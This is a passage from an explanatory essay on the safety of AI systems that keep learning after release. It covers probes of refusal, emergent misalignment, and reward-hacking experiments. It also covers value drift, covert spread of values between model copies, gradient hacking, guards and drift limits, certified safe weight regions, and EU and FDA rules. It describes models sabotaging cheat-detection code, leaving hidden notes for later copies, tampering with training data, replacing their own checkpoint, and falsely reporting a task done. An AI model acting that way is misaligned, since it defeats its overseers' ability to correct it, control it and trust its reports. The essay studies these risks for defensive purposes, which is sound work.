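They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the formatting that the model processes between the request and the start of its answer. To measure change, they divided the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores, then divided the result by the original model's. A value of 1 means that the probe separates the two groups as well as before.

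| Where the probe reads | Refusals largely kept (median) | Refusals weakened (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.87 | 0.38 |

When applied at the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found something similar in three coding models trained on 300 harmful examples. Probes could still tell harmful requests from benign ones, even though the models complied with the vast majority of the harmful ones. A monitor that checked only whether a model encoded harmfulness would have approved all these models.

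The probe just before the answer was much more informative. Within each model, every version with weakened refusals scored lower on this probe than every version with intact refusals. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the probe's separation had also fallen early, to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen less than half as far as it eventually would.

However, a falling score at this position does not by itself show that a model has become less safe. Cao and colleagues also trained a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to safety, and its separation fell to 0.72 even in versions that kept their refusals. Fine-tuning on answers changes the activations just before an answer, whatever the topic. Operators would therefore need to know how far a score can normally fall, which they could learn by comparing probe scores with behaviour over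 many trial updates.

A probe shows only what information the activations carry, not whether the model uses it. Cao and colleagues studied models that had changed as a side effect of harmless training. A model deliberately trained to keep its probe scores steady would be a harder test.

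## How a system's aims might change as it learns

A model can stop refusing dangerous requests without acquiring any new goal. A deeper change would affect its aims, meaning the outcomes its choices tend to promote across many situations. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, describes three ways a model's aims could change after release. An agent might be rewarded for bad habits in its work, it might reflect on its values and reorganise them, or copies of it might pass values to one another. There is good experimental evidence that training on a narrow task can change a model broadly, but much less evidence about reflection or the spread of values between copies.

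### Rewards met on the job

Before release, developers choose which tasks a model trains on. They can remove a task that rewards cheating, or balance it with examples of honest behaviour. But an agent that learns while doing its job trains on whatever the work contains. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the same sequence, compares this learning to an extra training phase whose objective is to do well at the job.

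People change under similar pressures. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and someone in sales may get better at manipulation. The post also cites an AI experiment in which Wang et al. (2026) trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

These examples show that a job can reward a bad habit, but not that the habit would spread to other situations. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bad habit can spread in this way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for instance praising tyrants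 or recommending violence, while the original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, about 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

In a control experiment, a model was trained on code with the same flaws, but the users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. This model did not become misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough to cause the change. It mattered whether the assistant was deceiving the user or doing what the user had asked.

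MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025, using reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, such as making a program exit early with a code that signals success. They then trained it on tasks where such tricks earned full reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

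After safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

Both experiments exposed their models to a far more concentrated bad influence than most jobs would. Every training answer in the first was harmful, and the researchers in the second chose tasks they knew the model could cheat on. Neither experiment shows that its model formed a stable new goal, and most of the GPT-4o model's answers after training were still acceptable. But an agent rewarded for cutting corners at work may well behave differently in other settings too, and its operator would not find out by testing it only on its work.

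### Reflection that reorganises values

AI researcher Richard Ngo coined the term value systematisation for when an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is utilitarianism. Most people value honesty, kindness and fairness separately, but a utilitarian may come to see each as a way of increasing welfare.

Suppose a coding assistant has three habits: it admits when tests fail, warns users about risky commands, and asks before deleting files. The principle "protect the user's interests" covers all three. Now a user confirms that an old backup should be deleted, but the assistant thinks the user will regret it. Under the old habit, the assistant would delete the backup because it has asked, but under the new principle it might keep it. As with the red doors, the two rules agreed in every earlier case but differ in this one.

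Systematisation can improve values, as when people have used it to extend moral concern to animals. It can also lead to monstrous conclusions, as when someone reduces ethics to preventing suffering and concludes that killing everyone would be justified.

An agent has an obvious reason to reflect on its methods, but less reason to question its aims. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several things that could prompt it to do so:

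- Its values may conflict. An agent trained to be both helpful and harmless has to decide which comes first when it cannot be both.
- Developers may ask for reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.
- A task may go beyond anything people have clear preferences about, so the agent has to work out what they would want.
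- The agent's picture of the world may change. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no deep fact about personal identity, and went on to argue that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's. An AI that values conscious welfare might similarly change its values if it came to believe that consciousness does not exist.

An agent with lasting memory can save any such conclusion and reason from it the next day.

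The sequence acknowledges that the argument has weak points. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* takes seriously the possibilities that agents will reflect only on strategy and that good initial training will keep reflection from changing their goals much. People often think hard for years about how to do their jobs without revising their ethics.

Two experiments provide indirect evidence about this. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and tracked groups of keywords that represented different values. In 22 of 54 runs, at least one core group disappeared. Claude models tended to compress their prompts, removing more groups than they added, and one prompt shrank to eight words. Gemini and GPT-4o kept replacing some values with others, so the total stayed about the same.

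The compression looks a little like systematisation, but a shorter prompt may only leave out values that the model still acts on. The weights never changed, so the model kept its trained values whatever the prompt contained. An experiment could show systematisation only if it found that a broader value now guided the behaviour that the missing values used to guide.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' answers with and without written reasoning, using a standard psychological scheme of ten basic values. Reasoning shifted the values that models reported towards self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) and conservation (such as security and tradition). However, this was a difference between two ways of answering rather than a change that accumulated, and some of the models were several years old.

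A better test, proposed in *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, would give a model two goals that apply in different contexts, put it in a situation where they conflict, and train it on its own reflections about what to do. Researchers could then check whether the model settles on one goal, and whether that goal governs its choices in situations it never reflected on.

### Spread between copies

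Many copies of a model may work at once, and some agents already share instruction files. If copies also share memories or weight updates, an unusual conclusion reached by one copy can spread to the rest. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen describes a case in which an AI occasionally objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. Its response is usually trivial, such as replacing meaningless filler text with something more pleasant. Once in a while, it leaves a note in a memory bank that people cannot read, encouraging later copies to take up the cause. If the concern grew strong enough, some copy might secretly tamper with the training data for the next model.

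Mallen argues that most values give an agent no particular reason to pass them on, but a long-term desire for influence does, because later copies that share it will work towards the same end. Selection could therefore make such values common even if they began as rare accidents, and many of them are dangerous.

Whether this happens depends on how many new copies each affected copy influences. If the average is 1.2 and stays there, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the 38th round. If it is 0.8, the spread dies out after about five cases in total. Mallen gives a reason to expect a higher number for influence-seeking values than for others, but not to expect a number above one. Deleting memories, keeping them separate or having somebody read them would all reduce the number.

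A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubted that dangerous values would first appear this way. The commenter reasoned that selection among text memories should be milder than reinforcement learning, so if intensive training has not produced power-seeking, ordinary use probably won't either. The commenter added that this is less reassuring if developers work hard against such values in training and do nothing about them afterwards. Training may also never include the situations that trigger the values. An agent might consider acquiring more computing power only once it has a real, ambitious task and real access.

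There are some examples of spread, but none of the full process that worries Mallen. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for a period on the social network X. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats this as a case in which an odd trait spread through text on the internet. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that encouraged users to post prompts that other people could use to recreate them. These cases show that a persona can spread through public text, but not that copies of a model have pursued a hidden long-term plan together.

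In the first post, Mallen called the risk speculative and said there were no clear examples. The later post calls it the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently and adversarially misaligned, but still considers it quite unlikely in the models then available, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic used a similar argument in its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, the only company report Mallen found that discussed the problem for a particular model. Because this argument relies on the limits of current models, it has to be made again for each more capable one.

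Text memories are easier to inspect than weights, but also easier to copy. An agent whose personality and experience are stored in a few files could start another agent with the same files, without stealing any weights.

The three processes could also combine. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and pass the goal on to other copies. Nobody has shown all three steps in one system, and people would have a chance to notice the problem at each step.

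### Could a model steer its own training?

A model that had an aim might try to keep training from changing that aim. Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Gradient hacking* discusses this possibility. The term describes a model deliberately behaving so that gradient descent updates it in a direction it prefers. For example, the model might check whether its goal had changed and perform badly if it had. Changes to the goal would then raise the loss, so training would avoid them.

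The usual reply is that gradient descent also changes the check. Beren Millidge made a version of this argument in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, and any computation that affects the loss gets a gradient. If the check makes performance worse, training will tend to weaken it.

A model with two numbers illustrates this. Let g represent the goal, with g = 0 the version the model protects and g = 1 the version training favours. The number c, which cannot fall below zero, is the strength of the check:

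L = ½(g − 1)² + cg²

At g = 0, the slope with respect to g is −1 however large c is, so the first step changes the goal a little. After that, the slope with respect to c is g², which is positive, so every step also weakens the check. The check therefore delays the change but doesn't prevent it. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the check takes about 150,000 steps to disappear. Without the check, g would cover 99% of the distance in about 460 steps.

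This suggests that it would be very hard for a model to protect particular weights from inside the network, especially since doing so would require information about how its behaviour depends on them. But this does not prove that no computation could protect itself, and real networks are far more complicated.

An agent that produces its own training data can influence what it learns through the actions it takes. If it takes some action only once in a million attempts, a batch of 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no example of it, and reinforcement learning cannot directly reward an action that never appears in the batch. SEAL's model has more influence because it writes its own training text, and Irregular's agent had still more because it ran the retraining itself.

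A model can affect its own training without planning to. Composer did so through its broken tool calls, and an agent stuck in a self-training loop does so by repeating itself. Deliberate steering would require a model to have a lasting aim, understand how its data turns into updates, and act on that understanding consistently. Influencing training through its own data is much easier for a model than gradient hacking in the original sense, but this possibility is not evidence that any model has such an aim.

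How much an agent can influence its future self through training depends on the training method. Mallen notes that when people score an agent's answers, they decide how strongly to reinforce each one, so the agent has no straightforward way to pass a message to its future self. Fine-tuning an agent on text it has written gives it a direct way to do so. An agent that could also alter its own reward would have even more control. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* thought the post should have discussed this problem, known as wireheading. The reply agreed that it deserved a mention, but pointed out that a continual learner need not have access to its reward mechanism.

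### Does open-ended learning make systems ruthless?

Steven Byrnes, who proposed the linear-algebra thought experiment above, expects a much larger change than a few bad habits. The February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that only two practical explanations exist for how an AI could achieve impressive things. It can imitate people who already know how, or it can search for actions that bring about some outcome, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.

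On this account, today's language models are fairly nice because they learned mainly by imitating people, who are mostly not ruthless. A system that optimises for outcomes lacks this protection. If its objective is to make the user happy, drugging the user counts as a solution. If its only reason not to lie is the penalty, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will require this kind of optimisation.

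In another thought experiment, millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and someone then opens it to find whole new sciences. Byrnes doubts that language models could do this. If they could, the linear-algebra argument implies that they would need continual learning, with ongoing updates to their weights. They would also need a way to select which new ideas to keep, because errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right. That selection needs a source of truth, which in practice is an objective. After enough learning, the objective shapes the system far more than the original human text does.

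In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes rejects the shortcut of having a model think for a while and then train on its conclusions, because it will sometimes train on mistakes, become confident in them and make more. The collapse that He et al. saw in long runs of majority-vote training is a small example. A commenter replied that an agent could run experiments and have people review its work before it trained on the results. That would provide an outside check, but there are no people in Byrnes's sealed box to review the work.

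The main objection is that developers can keep training a model's character while it learns. If each year of deployment adds as much training as the original human text, that text makes up only a tenth of the total after nine years. But if one in twenty of the new updates is character training, that share doesn't shrink over time. A commenter who made this objection to Byrnes gave such measures a better than 50% chance of keeping AI systems nice, but was less confident about superintelligence. The commenter also pointed out that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values, and that they usually notice when pursuing a subgoal has led them away from what they care about.

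Byrnes replied that character training relies on how words and behavior go together in human text. Training a model to describe itself as honest makes it more honest because people who promise honesty there usually mean it. If they had always lied after saying so, the same training would make the model dishonest. The further the weights move from their original state, the less reason there is to expect training on such descriptions to have the intended effect. Developers could use a frozen model as a judge instead, but strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training might not reverse the drift. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* raises a similar concern about heavy reinforcement learning, which differs so much from how people learn that a model could keep a familiar manner without the character that goes with it in a person.

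Another commenter questioned whether an AI must either imitate people or be ruthless. People invented science by pursuing outcomes, but most also have social instincts that limit what they will do. A model might acquire something similar from human text and use it to guide later learning. Byrnes agrees that human brains combine the pursuit of outcomes with social instincts and is trying to work out how, but doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build that combination into an AI.

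I find Byrnes convincing on the need for an outside source of truth, but less convincing on what follows from it. An objective that determines which ideas survive doesn't have to determine everything else about a system, and developers could train on several objectives at once. The Anthropic experiment partly supports both sides. Rewarding outcomes damaged the model's behaviour well beyond the rewarded tasks, but changing how the researchers described the tasks prevented most of the damage. The experiment involved far less learning than Byrnes has in mind, so it can't settle what would happen in the long run.

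How much the system learns matters a great deal. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* suggested that AI could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because existing concepts leave plenty to do. An agent that spends a year learning one company's software would need to invent even less. Byrnes's argument gives little reason to expect such an agent to become ruthless, although its work could still reinforce the wrong habits.

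### What learning could do for alignment

Learning after release could also help developers correct a model. When a model with fixed weights misbehaves in an unforeseen situation, the quickest fix is usually to add an instruction to its prompt. A model that learns continually could instead train on the failure, and might then handle similar cases that the instruction would not have covered. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that methods that teach skills well may not teach values as well. Later learning could also undo the correction, so developers would have to keep testing for the original fault.

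If an agent stores its memories as text, a monitor can read what the agent has learned as well as watch what it does. A commenter on the post suggested that an agent's choice of what to remember may be a better sign of its values than its answers are, and harder to fake. For example, suppose an assistant records little about whether its code worked but a great deal about which phrases made users approve it. That would be a good reason to investigate, even if every conversation looked fine.

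Such notes are a far from perfect sign of an agent's aims. An agent may keep them because its task rewards approval rather than because it values approval for its own sake. Its notes may also leave out what guides its behaviour. If developers rewarded agents for having reassuring memories, the agents would probably produce them whatever their aims were.

Memory could also improve an agent's reports about itself. Some systems delete a model's reasoning after each answer, so the model may no longer have the relevant record when it is later asked why it did something. With a lasting record, an honest agent could more accurately describe what it did last month, and investigators could compare its account with the logs.

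## Ways to keep learning in deployment within limits

The simplest way to stop a model from drifting is to discard what it has learned, as aTTT does after each task. The agent loses useful lessons along with bad ones, so it would have to relearn a codebase's date convention on every task. A reset between tasks doesn't limit drift within a task, and clearing the adapter leaves in place any notes the agent has written or files it has edited.

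Operators who want to keep some learning can instead limit how much the model changes, how it stores what it learns, or how updates reach users.

### Small changes to the weights

A small adapter limits how many parameters training can change, and removing it restores the original model exactly, but it limits changes in behaviour much less. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adapter training on ordinary instructions weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals less than training all the weights did, but the resulting model was still unsafe.

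An operator could also limit how far each weight moves from its tested value. This limit is easy to enforce, but how far the weights move is a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, because a network can multiply a small change in one weight by a large value in another. Take the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x again, and let each weight move by at most 0.1.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for x = 1 at the start | Possible outputs within the limit |
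|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.81 to 1.21 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1 | 0 to 2.02 |

The same limit constrains the first network fairly tightly but barely constrains the second. Conversely, moving from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10) covers about 9 units without changing any output.

Measuring behaviour directly avoids this problem. Training can include a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated model and the original, averaged over a sample of requests. But this average can miss rare changes. If an update alters the response to one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The operator therefore has to add sensitive requests to the sample, and can add only those that someone has thought of.

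Some safety researchers have proposed adding up the agent's divergence from the original model as it works, and handing the task back to the original model once the total passes a limit. This requires running both models. A limit high enough for thousands of words also allows one decisive change, because raising the probability of a single word, such as "delete", from 1% to 99% adds only about 4.5 to the total.

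### Certified safe regions

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the single distance limit with a region of weights fitted to the particular network. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with weights θ does on an example, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let M(θ, D′) be the change that an update method makes after receiving data D′. The method is δ-safe if

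E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every possible D′

where E is the average over the original task. With δ = 0.1, the model must stay at least 90% accurate on that task whatever it learns from, even if an attacker chooses the data.

A method that never changes the model is δ-safe if the model was good enough to begin with. To allow useful learning, the researchers look for the largest connected region around θ in which every setting of the weights meets the requirement, which they call a locally invariant domain. If an update lands outside this region, the system moves the weights to the nearest point inside. The guarantee therefore holds for any training algorithm and any data.

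In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer and produces a range certain to contain every possible output. For a classifier, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible scores for all the others. An optimiser widens the box, with a penalty whenever worst-case accuracy falls too low. The researchers then check the finished box against the actual requirement.

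Suppose the two-weight network's output for x = 1 must stay between 0.8 and 1.25. From (1, 1), each weight can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, which keeps the output between 0.81 and 1.21. From (0.1, 10), a box that lets w₁ range from 0.09 to 0.11 and w₂ from 9 to 11 gives the same output range. The gradient step that took this fragile network to (0.2, 10.001) would leave the box, so the system would set w₁ to 0.11, and the output would be 1.10 instead of 2.00. The calculation uses the weights themselves, so Bakman and colleagues' theorem about black-box tests does not rule it out.

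The certificate also has to allow for luck in the choice of test examples. For a score between 0 and 1, N random held-out examples and a permitted failure probability β, the safety margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05 this is 0.039, so a measured worst-case accuracy of 94% certifies about 90%.

The largest network that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified as a whole was a small handwritten-digit recogniser with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. It learned the digits two at a time, and its accuracy was competitive with standard methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. With ResNet18, a larger image network, they certified only the classifier on top. With language models, they froze the model's own weights and certified only a single linear layer that classified its output vectors as hate speech or other text, or as positive, neutral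 or negative reviews. These certificates were useful, and performance on new data was sometimes as good as without the limits.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the method can in principle accommodate models of any size. The guarantee would still hold for larger models, but the weight changes it permits might be too small for the model to learn. Interval bounds get looser in deeper and wider networks because they allow for combinations of extreme values that could never occur together. As a result, the early layers of a deep network can end up almost frozen.

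Computing time is a smaller obstacle, at least for small networks. Learning a pair of digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The loss of flexibility is more serious. In one digit experiment, a model confined to a plain safe region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used a sample of data from that task to decide which weights needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such a sample, their best result was 39%. The method therefore works best when operators know roughly what the model will learn next, which an agent's operator often doesn't.

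A certificate also covers only what φ measures, on data like the test data. For example, a certificate for accuracy at detecting hate speech gives no assurance about privacy. One certificate can cover several requirements, but the safe region gets smaller because it has to satisfy all of them. Nobody has a φ that measures whether a general-purpose agent is acting acceptably in every situation it might meet.

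### Lessons stored as text

An agent can learn without changing its weights by writing down lessons, which its operator can read and delete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares correcting a document to fixing a reference, and correcting weights to brain surgery.

The loss in performance may be small at first, judging by Mirtaheri and colleagues' results on short sequences of tasks, but it could grow once the notes no longer fit in the context. If Byrnes is right about linear algebra, notes also can't replace learning that builds new concepts on top of one another.

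A memory written in plain English may still not be fully legible. Many systems choose which notes to load by comparing vectors, so a person who reads a note may not be able to tell when the agent will use it. The agent may also act on a note without mentioning it, and there may be too much to read. An agent that writes 200 words after each of 50 tasks a day produces 10,000 words a day, which would take a person about 40 minutes to read. With a hundred such agents, the operator would need another model to do most of the reading.

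Text also spreads more easily than an adapter, because any model that can read a note can use it, while an adapter fits only the model it was trained for. This matters for Mallen's concern about values passing between copies. But updates to shared weights spread even faster, because a new checkpoint reaches every user at once, and nobody can read what it has learned. Text is therefore safer as long as each agent keeps its own notes and somebody reviews a lesson before other agents can load it. This review also slows down the sharing of useful lessons.

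### Fixed and changeable parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests dividing a model into stable components that hold its safe behaviour and "plastic" components that learn. Current models have no such division, because the same weights support both safety and other abilities.

Freezing part of a network's weights does not freeze that part's behaviour. Training an adapter leaves all the original weights unchanged, but the model can still stop refusing harmful requests because the frozen weights now receive different activations. Real separation would require a component that the learning part can't influence or override. A guard, a separate model that judges an agent's actions before they take effect, comes closer to this.

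*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) reverses the usual arrangement by freezing the model that does the work and letting the safety components learn. After each task, the system revises a set of written rules, including lessons from earlier mistakes, limits on what the agent may do, and instructions for acting on the guard's verdicts. The guard, a four-billion-parameter model, learns more slowly. After 512 tasks, reinforcement learning updates it on its past verdicts, with a larger penalty for passing an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one. Another penalty keeps it close to the original guard.

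The table shows results over a sequence of 1,024 tasks, some with ordinary hazards and others with deliberate attacks. SHE, the strongest rival system, also revises written rules.

| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed guard | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SHE | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, nothing learning | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SafeCoEvo, only the rules learning | 18.0% | 75.2% |
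| SafeCoEvo, rules and guard learning | 14.0% | 76.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the written rules, which people can read and correct. Retraining the guard reduced unsafe outcomes by another four percentage points.

What the system learned did not always help on new tasks. Cheng and colleagues froze what it had learned from the first 512 tasks and tested it on new ones. In 200 tasks with attacks, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% without this learning to zero with it. In 100 tasks with ordinary hazards, they rose from 17% to 23%, and returned to 17% only after the guard had trained on the full sequence of tasks. An operator who looked only at the combined score would have missed this increase.

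### Who checks the guard?

Cheng and colleagues' guard learned from the benchmarks' official scoring, which marked whether each outcome was unsafe. In ordinary use, somebody has to supply that judgement, and the agent's own report is a poor substitute. In one of their examples, a user reported power cuts in the north of a city. The agent guessed which of three numbered sectors this meant and ordered maintenance there. It then checked the system, which still listed no maintenance as dispatched, but told the user that maintenance had been dispatched. A guard that learned from this report would have counted the failure as a success.

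A deployed guard also gets one-sided feedback. The harm from an action it wrongly allows may come to light, but when it blocks a harmless action, nobody sees what would have happened. The guard can therefore stay too cautious until people review a sample of the blocked actions.

Longer training isn't a safe default either. On Cheng and colleagues' validation tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes was lowest, at 6.6%, after 13 passes through the guard's training data, then rose even though the training loss stayed low. The researchers could choose the best version because they had tasks the guard did not train on.

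A second guard that learns from the same feedback would be open to the same errors, so the check has to be something that feedback doesn't change, such as a locked set of test cases or the original guard, frozen and running alongside the new one. A frozen guard will miss new kinds of attack, so it should not automatically overrule the new one. Cases where the two disagree are worth having a person examine.

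### Logs, triggers and approval

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes detailed logs of what a deployed model learns. After an accident, investigators need to know whether the original training, later learning, or both caused it. To replay an update exactly, they need the earlier checkpoint, the data in order, the update rule and the random seed. Changing only the seed made a large difference to refusals in some of Cao and colleagues' runs. Such a log may contain a lot of private user data. Even a complete log can give no warning if each harmful example in it looks innocent by itself.

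Drift bounds are meant to give earlier warning. Under this proposal, a deployed model has to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding the limit triggers a new evaluation. The comparison has to be with the tested version, not the previous one. If a company updates its model every five hours and allows each version to be 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by 3.3 points over a week's 33 updates without any update breaking the rule. The trigger also depends on the chosen measure, which can miss some changes, like any other sample of behaviour.

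Developers could also repeat alignment training on a schedule, such as before each redeployment, so that safety training again comes last. This takes computing power and may erase some of what the model has learned, and the model can drift again between training sessions. The repeated training also has to resemble the model's work, since training on ordinary conversations did not fix the agent's behaviour in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

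Separate approval for training and release would have stopped the agent in Irregular's study from replacing its own checkpoint without review. The delay is tolerable for a monthly release but not for an adapter that changes every five steps. Separate approval fails if the approver sees only test results that the agent produced, or approves so many updates that the review becomes a formality.

The Initiative's most demanding proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need ongoing access to the model's weights, training data and updates. The Initiative acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed.

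### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a rule for systems that keep learning. The Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

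A "substantial modification" to an AI system requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out this definition. It was published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

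Under the exception in Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must have assessed them at that time. CERRE concludes that learning from users can qualify, but only within the limits of the original risk assessment.

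This wording comes from the original Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026, has since amended Article 43, according to a notice on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet show the amendments. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the Omnibus's changes against the original Act. According to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then can stay there without a new assessment until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether learning alone could count as such a change.

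The exception gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly, because anything they leave out may require another assessment. For hiring software, the original Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so the company that plans the learning can also judge whether the plan is adequate.

CERRE's examples show how hard it is to decide what counts as a substantial modification. An employer might retrain a hiring tool every year on recent applications of the same kind and find that its accuracy has shifted between demographic groups. In another example, a hospital has one system that scores patients' surgical risk and a second that uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly people. The second system's warnings may then get worse, although nobody has changed it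 and neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

Many small updates can also add up to a large one. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office consider periodic reassessment of their combined effect, but warns that this would burden providers. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar but more detailed procedure, in which a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. FDA guidance asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new submission for each one.

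Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite the FDA's approach as a possible use for their certificates, because it requires manufacturers to show in advance that planned updates are safe. The agency reviews the plan and requires each update to pass the tests in it, but does not require a mathematical proof. A plan for software that measures the heart in ultrasound images might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the error on a fixed set of test images stays below a limit, but it would not cover teaching the software to look for tumours.

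The drawback is that manufacturers have to foresee what their devices will need to learn. An update can also pass every test in the plan and still cause a problem nobody thought to test for.

### Do these rules fit a general-purpose agent?

Both sets of rules suit a system with a defined purpose and a measurable standard of performance. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare a modified version with. The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices and start from the device's intended use.

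Under the AI Act, someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes responsible for it as the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE says this rule does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. For example, an agent with access to a company's records might start comparing job applicants as part of a wider task, although nobody had deployed it for hiring.

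Retraining makes responsibility even harder to assign. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider. Suppose the company in Irregular's experiment had run a hiring tool on the same checkpoint as its kelp translator. The agent could have made the company the legal provider of a modified hiring tool by fixing the translator, without anyone there knowing the hiring tool had changed.

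A provider could plan the limits of learning rather than its content. For an agent that handles insurance claims, the plan could specify the permitted data sources, the update rule, the decisions that a person must make, and the maximum drift from the assessed version. This is close to what the EU exception and the FDA's plans already require. This approach would not work for an agent that may learn anything from any task, because its provider could not say in advance which behaviours to test.
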